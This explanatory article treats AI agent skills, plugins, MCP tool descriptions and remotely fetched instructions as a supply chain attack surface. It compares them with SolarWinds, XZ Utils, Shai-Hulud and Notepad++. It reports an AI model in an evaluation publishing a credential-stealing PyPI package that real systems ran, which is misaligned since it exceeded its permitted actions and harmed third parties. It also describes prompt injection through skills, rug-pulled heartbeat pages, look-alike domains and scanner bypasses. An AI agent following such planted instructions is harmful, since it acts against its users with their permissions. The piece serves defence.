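# Remotely updated instructions and skills as a supply chain attack surface for AI agents

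## What are agent skills, plugins and remotely fetched instructions?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it read files, run commands and use accounts for its user. Much of what it does depends on text written by someone other than the user. A skill is a folder of instructions for some kind of task, and a plugin bundles skills with other components. The model also reads the descriptions that come with outside tools, and some agents follow remote instructions, which they fetch from a network address while running. Agents depend on such text roughly as programs depend on software libraries, which exposes them to a similar risk of supply chain attacks. In a supply chain attack, the attacker tampers with something the victim receives from a supplier instead of breaking into the victim's machine. When a supplier provides instructions, anyone who can change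 them can direct the agent with its user's permissions.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the skill format in October 2025 and released the specification as an open standard that December. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) count several dozen agent products that have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex. They also describe community marketplaces with hundreds of thousands of skills, and report that the major ones require no security review before publication.

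### How text steers an agent

*Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) defines an agent as a program that runs in a loop, with a model deciding what to do next in each round. Ordinary software around the model, called a harness, assembles the context, which is all the text the model is given to choose its next step. The context includes standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model then produces text. If that text is a request to use a tool, for example to open a file, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop runs until the task is finished or something stops it.

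Everything in an agent's context can affect its next step, so a sentence there can work like a line of code, but without any of the guarantees of code. An interpreter gives each command in a program a fixed meaning, so a reviewer can work out what the program will do. An instruction such as "Read the form guide before filling in a form" has an effect only because models tend to follow such instructions, and Steinder and Franke stress that identical inputs to an agent produce a range of behaviours.

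A model receives commands and the material it should work on as one stream of text, and no grammar separates the two. Li and colleagues compare this with database software, where programmers solved a related problem by sending the query and the user's data through separate channels, so that the data can never become part of the query.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text where a model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. The project behind the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, explains that this works because models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones that an attacker embedded in a web page, an email or a calendar event. It cites a demonstration in which an agent that could also run code read the description of a calendar event, and that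 was enough to start an attack.

A model or filter may detect an instruction in a calendar entry because it is out of place there. A skill file consists entirely of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow, so a malicious one is harder to spot.

### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

The only file a skill must have is SKILL.md. Under the Agent Skills *Specification*, this file opens with a short header that gives the skill's name, in at most 64 characters, and describes what the skill does and when to use it, in at most 1,024. The instructions follow the header in ordinary prose, with no restrictions on form. The skill's folder may also hold scripts the agent can run, reference documents it can read, and assets such as templates.

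Agents load all this in stages, to save room in the context:

1. At startup the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the context. This costs about 100 tokens per skill (a token is the unit in which models read text, usually a little shorter than a word).
2. When a task seems to match a description, the agent loads the whole of SKILL.md. The specification recommends fewer than 5,000 tokens.
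3. The agent opens reference files and runs scripts only when the instructions or the task call for them.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) uses a skill for PDF files as its example. Claude has already seen the skill's description, so when a user asks it to fill in a form, it reads SKILL.md. That file points to forms.md, which has directions for filling in forms, so Claude reads that too. The folder also has a Python script that extracts the fields from a PDF. Claude can run the script without reading it, so only the output enters the context. This is efficient, but Claude then has no chance to object to what the script contains.

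The choice at the second stage depends on the skill's description, which the skill's author writes. The author therefore has a good deal of influence over when the skill is used and what happens then.

Most skills have a SKILL.md file short enough to read in a few minutes. For *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 138,133 distinct public SKILL.md files and found a median body of 169 lines, or 687 words. These figures exclude any accompanying scripts and reference files.

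In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the text of a skill stays in the conversation once loaded and guides later turns, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*. Claude Code also watches the user's skill folders and picks up edits during a session. A skill in these folders can contain marked shell commands, which Claude Code runs and replaces with their output before the model sees the text. These commands are actual code, and the user's permission rules apply to them, but the model doesn't decide whether they run.

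### What plugins and MCP servers add

A plugin is an installable bundle that may contain skills, commands for the user to call, connections to tools, and hooks, which are scripts that run on set events. In August 2026, Benjamin Kapner of Red Hat, a software company that also sells signing and supply chain tools, analyzed these parts as attack surfaces. A session-start hook runs every time the user opens the agent, before the user types anything. Bundled scripts can also run without a model involved. A malicious plugin may therefore do its damage through ordinary code, without having to manipulate a model's behavior.

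An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, running either on the user's machine or elsewhere. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, the agent's software requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, natural-language description and input definition. The model reads the descriptions when it decides which tool to call and how, so a tool description is third-party text that can steer the agent, even though it looks like documentation.

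The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time, and a server that has declared support for change notices should send one when this happens. How the agent responds depends on its software. In a feature request on Cursor's forum, a user reported that the company's command-line agent ignored these notices and fetched the list again only after a restart. The 28 July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) removed sessions from the protocol, so each request now stands alone. Kapner notes that the operator of a plugin's remote server can change what it returns without touching the plugin's repository, so there is no code change to review.

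### One skill from author to update

Suppose an independent developer writes a harmless skill for filling in PDF forms, puts it in a plugin and lists it in a marketplace for Claude Code.

The developer keeps the files in an online repository. Co-maintainers can change the text there, and so can anyone who takes over one of their accounts. Users see such a change only if they follow the repository.

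In Claude Code, a marketplace is a catalogue file that lists each plugin's name and where to fetch it, in a format described in Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*. If an entry names only a repository, installation fetches whatever is on the default branch at that moment. Whoever controls the plugin's repository can then change what the next user receives, and so can the catalogue's owner, by pointing the entry somewhere else.

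When a user installs the plugin in an interactive session, Anthropic explains, the install command opens a details pane with the plugin's description and, in many cases, a list of the skills, hooks and servers it will add. For a plugin from a custom marketplace, the pane may instead show a note that Claude Code will discover the components at installation. Anthropic does not list the full instructions among the pane's contents, so a user who wants to read SKILL.md has to open it separately. After the user picks a scope, Claude Code normally copies the plugin into a folder on the user's machine.

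The agent works from that local copy, which the developer can no longer change directly. Other software on the machine can still change it, including another skill with permission to write files. Li and colleagues point out that the skills framework does not check whether the files on disk match the version the user approved. The PDF skill may also bring in outside text through a script's output or a web page it sends the agent to. This text is not in the installed folder, and the user may never see it.

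Updates let the developer send new text to the user after installation. By default, Claude Code automatically updates plugins from Anthropic's official marketplaces, with two exceptions, and from marketplaces added through a claude.ai account. For all other marketplaces, including this developer's, automatic updates are off until the user turns them on. After an automatic update, the user sees a notice with the plugin's name. The running session keeps the old version, and the next session loads the new one without further approval. Users who update manually can choose when to accept new text, which is an advantage, but they still have to look for what changed.

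Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, automatically installs reviewed updates to marketplace plugins when the user returns to the window or at periodic checks, according to a company reply in the forum thread *Plugin updates, local overrides, and cursor.directory trust boundary. Documentation gaps*. Users could not compare versions in the interface or stay on a particular one. The company also points users to cursor.directory, a community collection without the same review. Adding an item from there copies it once, and the author cannot push later changes.

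The channels differ mainly in when the text stops changing:

| When the content is fixed | Examples | Who can change it afterwards | What the user sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copied once at installation | A skill folder copied by hand; an item from cursor.directory | Software with access to the local files | No change from the author until the user copies it again |
| Updated automatically | Plugins from most official Claude Code marketplaces; Cursor marketplace plugins | The author and the marketplace's operator | A notice in Claude Code; no version display in Cursor |
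| Served afresh each session | Tool descriptions from an MCP server | The server's operator | Depends on the agent's software |
| Fetched on a schedule | A heartbeat, such as the one on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents | Whoever controls the network address | Often nothing, unless the user reads the agent's logs |

A heartbeat is a scheduled run in which an agent works through a standing task list without a prompt from its user. If a task is to fetch a page and follow it, the page's text has no fixed version. Claude Code also updates some instructions remotely. It downloads skills that a user has enabled on claude.ai, checks for changes about every 10 minutes while the session is active, and replaces an edited skill in the running session. But the harness fetches those skills from one known account, whereas in a heartbeat the agent itself reads whatever is at the address that day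 and acts on it.

### Hashes, signatures, commits and pins

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single byte changes the result. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes mean the files are identical, though not that they are safe. Zhang and colleagues used hashes to remove duplicate skills from their collection.

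A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a particular file. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. If the file changes, the check fails. The user needs other evidence of who holds the key, and a correctly signed file can still be harmful.

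Git is the version control system behind GitHub and similar sites. A commit is a snapshot of all the files in a Git repository, with a link to the previous snapshot. Git names each commit by a hash, usually 40 characters long, so a commit's name always refers to the same content. A branch name such as "main" is a label that moves forward with every new commit on that branch. A tag such as "v2.0" is also a label, normally for a release, and anyone with enough access to the repository can move it.

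Pinning means accepting only one exact version, identified by its hash. The owner of a Claude Code marketplace can pin a plugin to a 40-character commit, or pin a zip archive to its SHA-256 hash, in which case the program refuses a download that does not match. Anthropic's documentation describes both options, although Kapner's article says Claude Code plugins have no version pinning or content hashes. His concern still partly applies, because the pins are optional and the marketplace's owner sets them. Users can tie the catalogue itself to a branch or tag but not to a commit, so its owner can later change the pins. Plugin authors can also set a version number that holds users on a release until the number changes, but this is a weaker control because the number is only a label that the author types. Cursor pins every installed plugin to a commit internally, then moves the pin at the next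 update. In a second forum thread, *Plugin Update & Version Management*, users who wanted to know their version were advised to look for the commit in the name of a folder on disk.

### The permissions a skill inherits

A skill normally has no permissions of its own. The agent carries out the skill's instructions through the user's account on the machine, so those instructions can reach whatever the agent can reach. On a developer's computer, this may include source code, saved passwords and keys for cloud services. The extent of this access depends on the product. Li and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment, on Anthropic's Claude API, but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code. Claude Code has since added optional isolation of files and network.

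In Claude Code, the experimental allowed-tools field in a skill's header lets the agent use the listed tools without asking during the turn that invokes the skill. It doesn't restrict other tools, which remain available under the user's usual permission settings. Those settings may still trigger a prompt before a risky command. But a skill in a project's repository can use the field to give itself broad approvals, and in non-interactive runs Claude Code applies them even in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. Anthropic advises reading the field before running Claude Code on such a repository. Li and colleagues add that Anthropic's toolkit for building agents ignores the field, so an auditor cannot tell from the file alone what effect the field will have.

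They describe the general problem using two sets. Let *A* be all the actions the agent can take, and let *D* be the actions that a skill declares in its description and header. The user approves the skill based on *D*. Since the specification does not require *D* to be complete, or require the agent's software to stay within it, the skill can direct the agent to take any action in *A*, including those outside *D* that the user never considered. For the PDF skill, *D* might be reading a form and writing a filled-in copy, while *A* includes sending files over the network.

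The approval also covers future sessions, and it is tied to the skill's identity rather than to the text the user had a chance to read. Anyone who later changes the instructions therefore gets the permission the user gave to the earlier text.

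## How have attackers used software updates and package registries before?

Software users gave this kind of open-ended permission long before agents existed. Someone who installs a program with automatic updates agrees to run whatever its supplier sends later, and a developer who adds a library to a project places the same trust in its maintainers. Attackers have exploited this trust at every stage between the supplier's source files and the customer's machine. A defense that would have stopped one of these attacks often would not have stopped another.

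### SolarWinds: code added during the build

SolarWinds sells Orion, a suite of network management tools that many large companies and US federal agencies used. According to the company's timeline, which Krebs on Security (2021) reported, attackers entered its development environment on 4 September 2019 and soon began testing whether they could insert code into Orion.

The attackers' tool ran on a server that carried out the build, the step that turns source files into a finished program. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate, reports that the tool checked once a second whether the build software was running and read that software's memory to see whether the product was Orion. If it was, the tool backed up one source file, replaced it with a version containing a backdoor, and restored the original when the build ended. A developer who opened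 the file before or after the build would have seen nothing wrong. Security engineers call this weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, because something can change after it is reviewed and before it is used.

The attackers took care not to cause a failed build, which would have brought developers to the server. Their tool compared hashes to confirm it was replacing the expected file, and the inserted code suppressed compiler warnings that might have revealed it.

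SolarWinds then signed the result and shipped it as an ordinary update. The signature was valid because the company had signed what its own build server produced. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) reports that roughly 18,000 organizations downloaded the update. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers sent more malware only to the few hundred that interested them.

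The backdoored updates began going out in March 2020. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor that December while investigating a break-in on its own network, fifteen months after the attackers first got into SolarWinds. SC Media reported that SolarWinds later acknowledged two customer support inquiries that, in hindsight, seemed related to the attack.

Reviewing the source code or checking the signature would not have caught this. SolarWinds could have caught it by building Orion a second time on a separate, isolated machine and comparing the results. That comparison only works if the build is reproducible, meaning that it produces a bit-for-bit identical program every time. Customers could not have run this check because Orion's source code was not public.

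### XZ Utils: a release that differed from its public source

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found in most Linux distributions. Enyedi cites a count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that depend on it directly or indirectly. Volunteers maintained it, and one contributor gradually earned enough trust to be allowed to change the code and publish releases. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) reports that malicious code then appeared in version 5.6.0, released in late February 2024, and in version 5.6.1, released on 9 March.

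The attacker put most of the backdoor in the public repository, inside two compressed files that looked like test data and that a reviewer cannot read as they read code. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, found the line that triggered the unpacking in a build script in the release archives, which distributions download to build their own packages, but not in the public source.

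The hidden script took effect only on 64-bit Linux and only during the build of a Debian or RPM package. Freund thought the package-build condition was meant to hinder investigators. The finished library then interfered with how the SSH server, the standard program for remote logins, checked a user's key.

Andres Freund, a database developer who says in the same post that he is not a security researcher, noticed that SSH logins on a Debian test system were using too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. A refused login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 because the backdoor was slowly searching the tables that list a program's functions. Version 5.6.1 already included the attacker's attempt to work around the memory errors. Freund published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first malicious release. By then few distributions had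 adopted either version, and most of those had done so only in pre-release editions. The 30,000 dependent packages are therefore a measure of the backdoor's potential reach, and its actual reach was much smaller.

Enyedi at one point describes this as the compromise of a maintainer's account. Freund thought it more likely that the maintainer was involved, since the same person had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. If Freund was right, stronger login security would not have helped, because the attacker was the account's rightful owner.

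Distributions would have avoided the trigger line if they had built from the public repository or compared the release archive with it. The payload would still have been in the test files, and the attacker might have added the trigger to the repository, but other developers could have seen it there. Repeating the build from the release archive would not have helped, because it would have reproduced the backdoor.

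### Poisoned packages on npm and PyPI

The SolarWinds and XZ attacks each took months of preparation. Attackers can work much faster on npm and PyPI, the package registries for JavaScript and Python, where anyone can publish. A single command installs a package and everything it depends on.

In typosquatting, an attacker publishes a package under a name close to that of a popular one and waits for someone to mistype the popular name. A variant exploits language models, which sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, notes that attackers can register those invented names in advance. Restricting installation to a list of approved packages protects an organization against both.

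Analytics Drift cites figures from Sonatype, a company that sells supply chain security products, in which malicious packages in public repositories rose from 55,000 in 2022 to 454,600 in 2025. These figures measure what attackers publish, and many of the packages may have had almost no users. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) reported another batch in December 2026, whose hidden malware used other Python packages as keys to unlock it.

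A missing package also led to an accident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. According to Trent, the Claude Mythos 5 model was taking part in a security evaluation that should have been cut off from the internet but was not. Setup instructions in the fictional test environment mentioned a Python package that did not exist. The model wrote one with code for stealing credentials, opened a PyPI account and published the package. Fifteen real systems, including a security company's scanner, downloaded and ran it in about an hour before PyPI's defenses removed it.

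Attackers usually reach more people by taking over a package that already has users. Google Cloud describes the usual method in its account of an attack on the npm package axios. The attacker hijacks a maintainer's account through phishing or a stolen login session, then publishes what looks like a routine update. Checking the package name doesn't catch this attack, because the malicious update is published under the real package's name.

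LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a common way to call different language models. In October 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), attackers used a leaked master key that nobody had revoked to steal GitHub tokens, then used them to take over the project's release process. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) explains that the resulting packages, version 1.107.0, ran a credential stealer whenever Python started and could fetch further code.

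### Shai-Hulud and its successors

A worm is a program that spreads by itself. Shai-Hulud, which appeared on npm in September 2025, turned the theft of publishing credentials into a cycle. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes the pattern that the incident response company Sygnia has seen:

1. Attackers compromise the maintainer of a widely used package, usually through phishing or a weakness in the release process, and publish a malicious version through the maintainer's normal channel.
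2. A script in the package runs automatically when someone installs it.
3. The malware searches the new machine for publishing keys, GitHub tokens, cloud credentials and other secrets.
4. If it finds publishing keys, it can release infected versions of the victim's own packages, and the cycle starts again.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages in the first outbreak. Cleanup was difficult in some cases Sygnia handled because the company had been using its own poisoned packages internally, so restoring a rebuilt system risked bringing the worm back.

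According to the security company Socket, cited in heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, a later version called Mini Shai-Hulud became active on 29 April 2026. TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. Its release process ran on GitHub Actions, a service that builds, tests and publishes software automatically. According to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*, the attacker copied a TanStack repository on 10 May and prepared a malicious change. The next day the attacker proposed the change to TanStack, used the proposal to plant files in a cache that the automated jobs shared, and triggered the release job.

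According to Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, the worm read short-lived identity tokens from the memory of the machine running the job and exchanged them for permission to publish on npm, so it did not need anyone's password. Projects had adopted these tokens to avoid storing long-lived keys, which thieves can steal and use for months. The tokens did not protect against malware already running inside the release process.

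NewMaxx (2026) points out in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* that the malicious packages also carried valid provenance, a verifiable record of where a file came from and how it was produced. Like the SolarWinds signature, this record did not show that the contents were safe. Google's threat analysts describe the use of the same technique by a criminal group they track as UNC6780. The group took tokens from the memory of GitHub Actions machines and published packages that passed automated trust checks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

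According to security companies' counts collected by NewMaxx, the attack hit 42 TanStack packages, and by 12 May the worm had spread to at least 169 packages across npm and PyPI. The package where it began had about 12.7 million downloads a week, or some 75,000 an hour. These download figures overstate the number of people exposed, because many projects hold their dependencies at an older version. One known victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software and faced a ransom demand. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intrusion stayed within the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

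An outside researcher noticed the attack on TanStack within 20 to 26 minutes. The maintainers marked the bad versions as deprecated within the hour, but npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package that others depend on, so the files stayed available for hours. The maintainers admitted in their post-mortem, which devtake summarizes, that they had no alerts of their own. They also credited luck, because the malware had broken the project's tests.

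TanStack could have prevented the attack by keeping outsiders' proposals away from the cache that its release job used. Requiring a person to approve each release would have added a second barrier, and GitHub has since outlined a plan for staged publishing, with a review period. Users could have protected themselves by waiting a few days before installing any new version. Such a delay works against an attack that someone discovers within the hour, but it would have done little against the SolarWinds attack, which went undiscovered for nine months.

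Socket advised victims to replace all exposed secrets immediately, but NewMaxx describes a wiper, which destroys data when the victim revokes a stolen token. It is therefore safer to isolate an infected machine before revoking anything.

On 8 July 2026 npm stopped running install scripts by default, which removed the second step of the cycle. Less than a month later, a new campaign used another way to run its code. *Shai-Hulud's New Frontier* (Yassin and Rapoport, 2026), an analysis for the security company Backslash, reports that the malware altered the settings of code editors and AI agents so that it ran when a developer opened a repository or started a session with a coding agent. Trent notes that these settings lie outside the package, so they can remain after the developer uninstalls it. In *Sha1-Hulud / Shai-Hulud*, Phoenix Security, which sells security software, advises developers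 to inspect the Claude Code and Visual Studio Code settings folders. It also calls a mismatch between a published package and its source code the only reliable signal for dependency scanners. The XZ release archives had such a mismatch.

Descendants of the Shai-Hulud worm were still spreading in October, when version 0.5.144 of the npm package tensorlake carried one, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026).

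### The hijacked coding assistant

In September 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident response company, described an intrusion at an unnamed software provider (The Hacker News, *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories*, 2026). An attacker took control of a developer's active session with a coding assistant, which then recommended software that the attacker had poisoned. After someone accepted the recommendation, the attacker used the session to install a credential stealer through a poisoned PyPI package.

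The attacker also stole GitHub tokens and spread Shai-Hulud across about 100 of the company's internal repositories, taking secrets and its products' source code. Another package, published under the company's own name, was also poisoned, and a second employee installed it, causing a second infection.

Mandiant's public account leaves out how the attacker took over the session, when this happened and how long it took the company to notice. Trent concludes that the attacker only needed to control the assistant's suggestions and did not need an exotic attack on the model, but too little has been published to tell whether this is right. The attacker may have injected a prompt, stolen a login or taken over the developer's machine, and each would require a different defense.

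Mandiant recommends checking any package an assistant suggests against an approved list and a known hash, keeping long-lived secrets out of reach of editor extensions, and sending all package downloads through a company-controlled repository. The approved list would probably have blocked the first package if the session could not bypass it. The second package carried the company's own name, so it might have passed a list of trusted names. Stopping it would have required checking it against the hash of a reviewed version.

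### Update hijacking: Codecov and Notepad++

An attacker can also tamper with the server that delivers the software, without touching the source, the build or the publisher's account. Codecov, a service that measures how much of a program its tests cover, gave customers a script that their build machines commonly downloaded again for each build. According to Codecov's notice, an attacker began changing this script on 31 January 2021. The company learned of it on 1 April, when a customer found that the downloaded script's hash did not match the one on GitHub. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* credits this kind of alertness with exposing both the Codecov and XZ attacks.

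The check worked because the hash and the script were in different places. *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (Monperrus, 2026) points out that a published hash offers no protection if the attacker also controls the server that publishes it. It adds that a server can send different scripts to different machines, and that a script run straight from the network leaves no file to inspect.

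The updater for Notepad++, a free text editor for Windows, fetched the latest version's address from the project's website, then downloaded and ran the installer at that address. From June 2025, attackers who had compromised the site's hosting provider redirected requests from chosen victims to their own servers. Rapid7's *Chrysalis, Notepad++, and Supply Chain Risk* (2026) connects the campaign to Lotus Blossom, an espionage group, and other researchers told the maintainer that the Chinese state was probably behind it.

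*Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), from the French academic security team CERT-Renater, reproduces the maintainer's statements, which include an account from the hosting provider. The attackers lost access to the server on 2 September, when the provider updated its system software during scheduled maintenance. But they still had passwords for the provider's internal services and could have used them to redirect updates until 2 December, when the provider finished replacing its credentials. A security expert who examined the case thought the attacks had stopped by 10 November.

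Few Notepad++ users received a malicious update. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) identified about a dozen targeted machines. They belonged to individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia; a government body in the Philippines; a financial organization in El Salvador; and an IT company in Vietnam. Kaspersky sees only machines that run its own products, so the true number may be higher. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in Notepad++* (2026) cites the researcher Kevin Beaumont, who had heard from three affected organizations by 2 December.

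Kaspersky saw the first malicious update in late July, and a user described the same behavior on the project's forum. The maintainer published a warning and a partial fix on 9 December, about six months after the attack began, and explained the hosting compromise on 2 February 2026. This attack was harder to spot than a malicious package that everyone receives, because most users who inspected their copy would have found a genuine one.

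The attack was possible because the updater did not properly verify what it downloaded. The project's signing certificate had expired. According to Notepad++ (2025), certificate authorities would issue a new one in the project's name only to a registered organization, so the maintainer founded a nonprofit. Installers carried a recognized signature again from 20 October 2025, but the updater did not start checking it until the December release. Kaspersky was still seeing malicious updates in late October, between those two changes.

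Notepad++ 8.9.2, released in February 2026, verifies both the installer and the server's response saying where to download it, according to ThaiCERT's *Notepad++ Enhances Update Security with “Double-Lock” Mechanism to Mitigate Supply Chain Threats* (2026). If the installer check had been in place, the attackers would have needed the project's signing key as well as control of its web traffic. Verifying the response makes it harder to direct users to a genuine but outdated installer. However, a signature alone doesn't show that a response is current. The Update Framework, a design for secure update systems, addresses this among other problems.

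### Five failure points

Some attacks involved more than one failure. The TanStack attacker compromised the build process and through it gained permission to publish packages. The Notepad++ hijack required both a compromised host and an updater that did not adequately verify its downloads.

| Failure point | Main example | Known reach | Time to discovery | Control that would have stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
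| Source | XZ Utils, 2024: a trusted maintainer hid a backdoor in test files and release archives | Mostly pre-release Linux versions | About five weeks; a developer investigated slow logins | Building from the public repository, with a second person reviewing changes |
| Build | SolarWinds, 2020: malware swapped a source file during the build | About 18,000 organizations downloaded it; a few hundred received further malware | About nine months; FireEye investigated its own break-in | A second build on an isolated machine, and a comparison of the results |
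| Publisher account | Shai-Hulud family, 2025–2026: stolen credentials released infected packages | More than 500 packages in the first outbreak; at least 169 in May 2026 | 20 to 26 minutes for TanStack; an outside researcher noticed | A person's approval of each release, outside the automated process |
| Distribution server | Codecov, 2021: an attacker altered a script that customers downloaded | Not known | Two months; a customer compared hashes | Automatic comparison with a hash kept on a separate system |
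| Checking by the client | Notepad++, 2025: the updater ran installers without proper verification | About a dozen machines in Kaspersky's data | About six months; researchers reported hijacked traffic | An updater that rejects anything without the project's valid signature |

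## What happens when an unchanged skill points to text that changes?

A skill can tell an agent to open a web page and do what the page says. Whoever controls that page can then give the agent new instructions without editing the skill, so the installed file's hash still matches and the user gets no update notice. Codecov's customers had a similar problem when their build machines kept downloading the altered script.

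### Moltbook's heartbeat

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that was new in January 2026, appealed mostly to users of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works through skills. To join, a user sent the agent a link to a skill file on Moltbook's website. As Willison explained in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026), the file contained instructions to download four files into a local folder, register an account and add a standing task. The task was to fetch heartbeat.md from Moltbook's site and follow its instructions whenever at least four hours had passed since the last visit.

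Moltbook's instructions were on its website, so they could change without any change to the skill on the user's machine. Willison wrote that users had better hope Moltbook's owner "never rug pulls or has their site compromised". A rug pull is a malicious change that someone makes to a skill, plugin or tool after users have come to trust it.

Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk, a company that sells security scanning, reproduce part of the heartbeat file (*Technical Report*, 2026). The file first told the agent to check for a new version of the skill and, if there was one, to download the skill and heartbeat files again over the local copies. An attacker who controlled the domain could therefore put a command in the heartbeat file, which each agent would read at its next check, or announce a new version and replace the skill stored on the user's machine. The replacement would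 have stayed there after Moltbook recovered its site, and it could have left out the step that checks for updates.

If the agents' checks were spread evenly over time, an attacker who controlled the domain for one hour would have reached up to a quarter of the agents then running, and one who controlled it for a little over four hours would have reached nearly all of them. Each agent would have acted with whatever access its user had given it. Willison mentions people who bought a separate computer for OpenClaw so that it could not wreck their main one, but who still connected OpenClaw to their private email, which the separate computer would not have protected.

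Beurer-Kellner and colleagues estimated in work published on 5 February that Moltbook's operator could have hijacked 1.5 million users, although the site's front page had shown 32,912 agents six days earlier. They do not say how many of the 1.5 million were separate agents that still ran the heartbeat, so a malicious page may have reached far fewer. Neither they nor Willison reports that anyone used the heartbeat for an attack.

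### AIR's landing-page skill

The security firm AIR tried a similar attack on real users, with a harmless payload. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, attributes AIR's report of 22 June 2026 to Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo. They said the experiment had taken less than an hour to prepare.

Their skill, brand-landingpage, offered to interview the user about a brand and build a web page for it with Stitch, Google's design tool. Its first phase told the agent to consult the documentation for the Stitch SDK, the software library that programs use to access Stitch, and to treat that documentation as "the ground truth". It also told the agent to install the library if it was missing and to handle the setup details without bothering the user.

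Hoppe points out that an honest author could have written all of this for a new and fast-changing product. The only problem he found in the file was that the documentation links near the end led to stitch-design[.]ai, a domain that AIR controlled. Google runs the real Stitch on its own domain.

The Hacker News reports that the link at first led to the genuine Stitch documentation. AIR proposed the skill to a GitHub marketplace repository that held 156 skills and had around 36,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. The repository's maintainers accepted it after a few days, and the new skill then appeared to share the repository's popularity. AIR also ran the skill through scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into the skills.sh marketplace, and all of them rated it safe. Marketers, salespeople and designers found the skill through an Instagram advertisement, then installed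 and used it.

Once enough people had the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which used these messages to count the agents it had reached. AIR reported roughly 26,000, some of them on corporate accounts.

That count is better evidence than a download figure, since each message meant that an agent had followed the new page and run the script. But nobody outside AIR has confirmed it. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* says the count should be read skeptically, because AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace, which it promoted at the end of the report. Neither news account makes clear whether AIR counted a user only once if the script ran several times. AIR also claimed that it could have taken full control of every agent. This is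 unconfirmed too, and what an attacker could have done would depend on each agent's permissions.

Other parts of the story have support beyond AIR's own account. Hoppe, who writes for a German company that teaches and consults on building software with agents, examined the records of the proposal and its review on GitHub. He also read the skill, which was still in the marketplace repository three months after AIR revealed the experiment. This evidence shows that the skill existed, that a popular marketplace accepted it, and that the file pointed to a look-alike domain. GitHub's records cannot show how many agents ran the script or what the page contained on a particular day.

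A second trace is a scanner's audit, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), which rated the skill "SAFE" on 23 April, two months before AIR's report. The audit lists the skill's link under external downloads, calls the look-alike address "the vendor's domain" and describes the installation as standard procedure. The Hacker News correctly attributes such verdicts to scanners examining only the submitted files and never the page behind a link. In this case, though, comparing the linked address with Google's own address for Stitch would have exposed the skill even while the page was still harmless.

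Trail of Bits, another security company, had already bypassed several of the same scanners by other means in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), published three weeks earlier, so the result did not depend on unusually weak scanners. Attackers also use outside pages in practice. PromptArmor's *50% of AI Skills Include External Packages or URLs* describes a family of 76 malicious skills that posed as connections to services such as Gmail. The skills claimed to need an extra program and sent Mac users to a text-sharing page for the command that would install it.

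### The gap between review and use

A skill that relies on an outside page has a time-of-check to time-of-use gap like the one in the SolarWinds build, but it can stay open for as long as the skill is installed:

1. An author publishes a skill file that contains a web address. The page at that address is harmless.
2. A reviewer or scanner reads the file. A careful one also opens the page, finds nothing wrong and approves the skill.
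3. The user installs the approved file. If the user pins it, the agent's software will reject any other version.
4. Whoever controls the address changes the page. No file on the user's machine changes, and no new version appears in the marketplace.
5. The agent uses the skill for a task, opens the address and follows the new page with the user's permissions.

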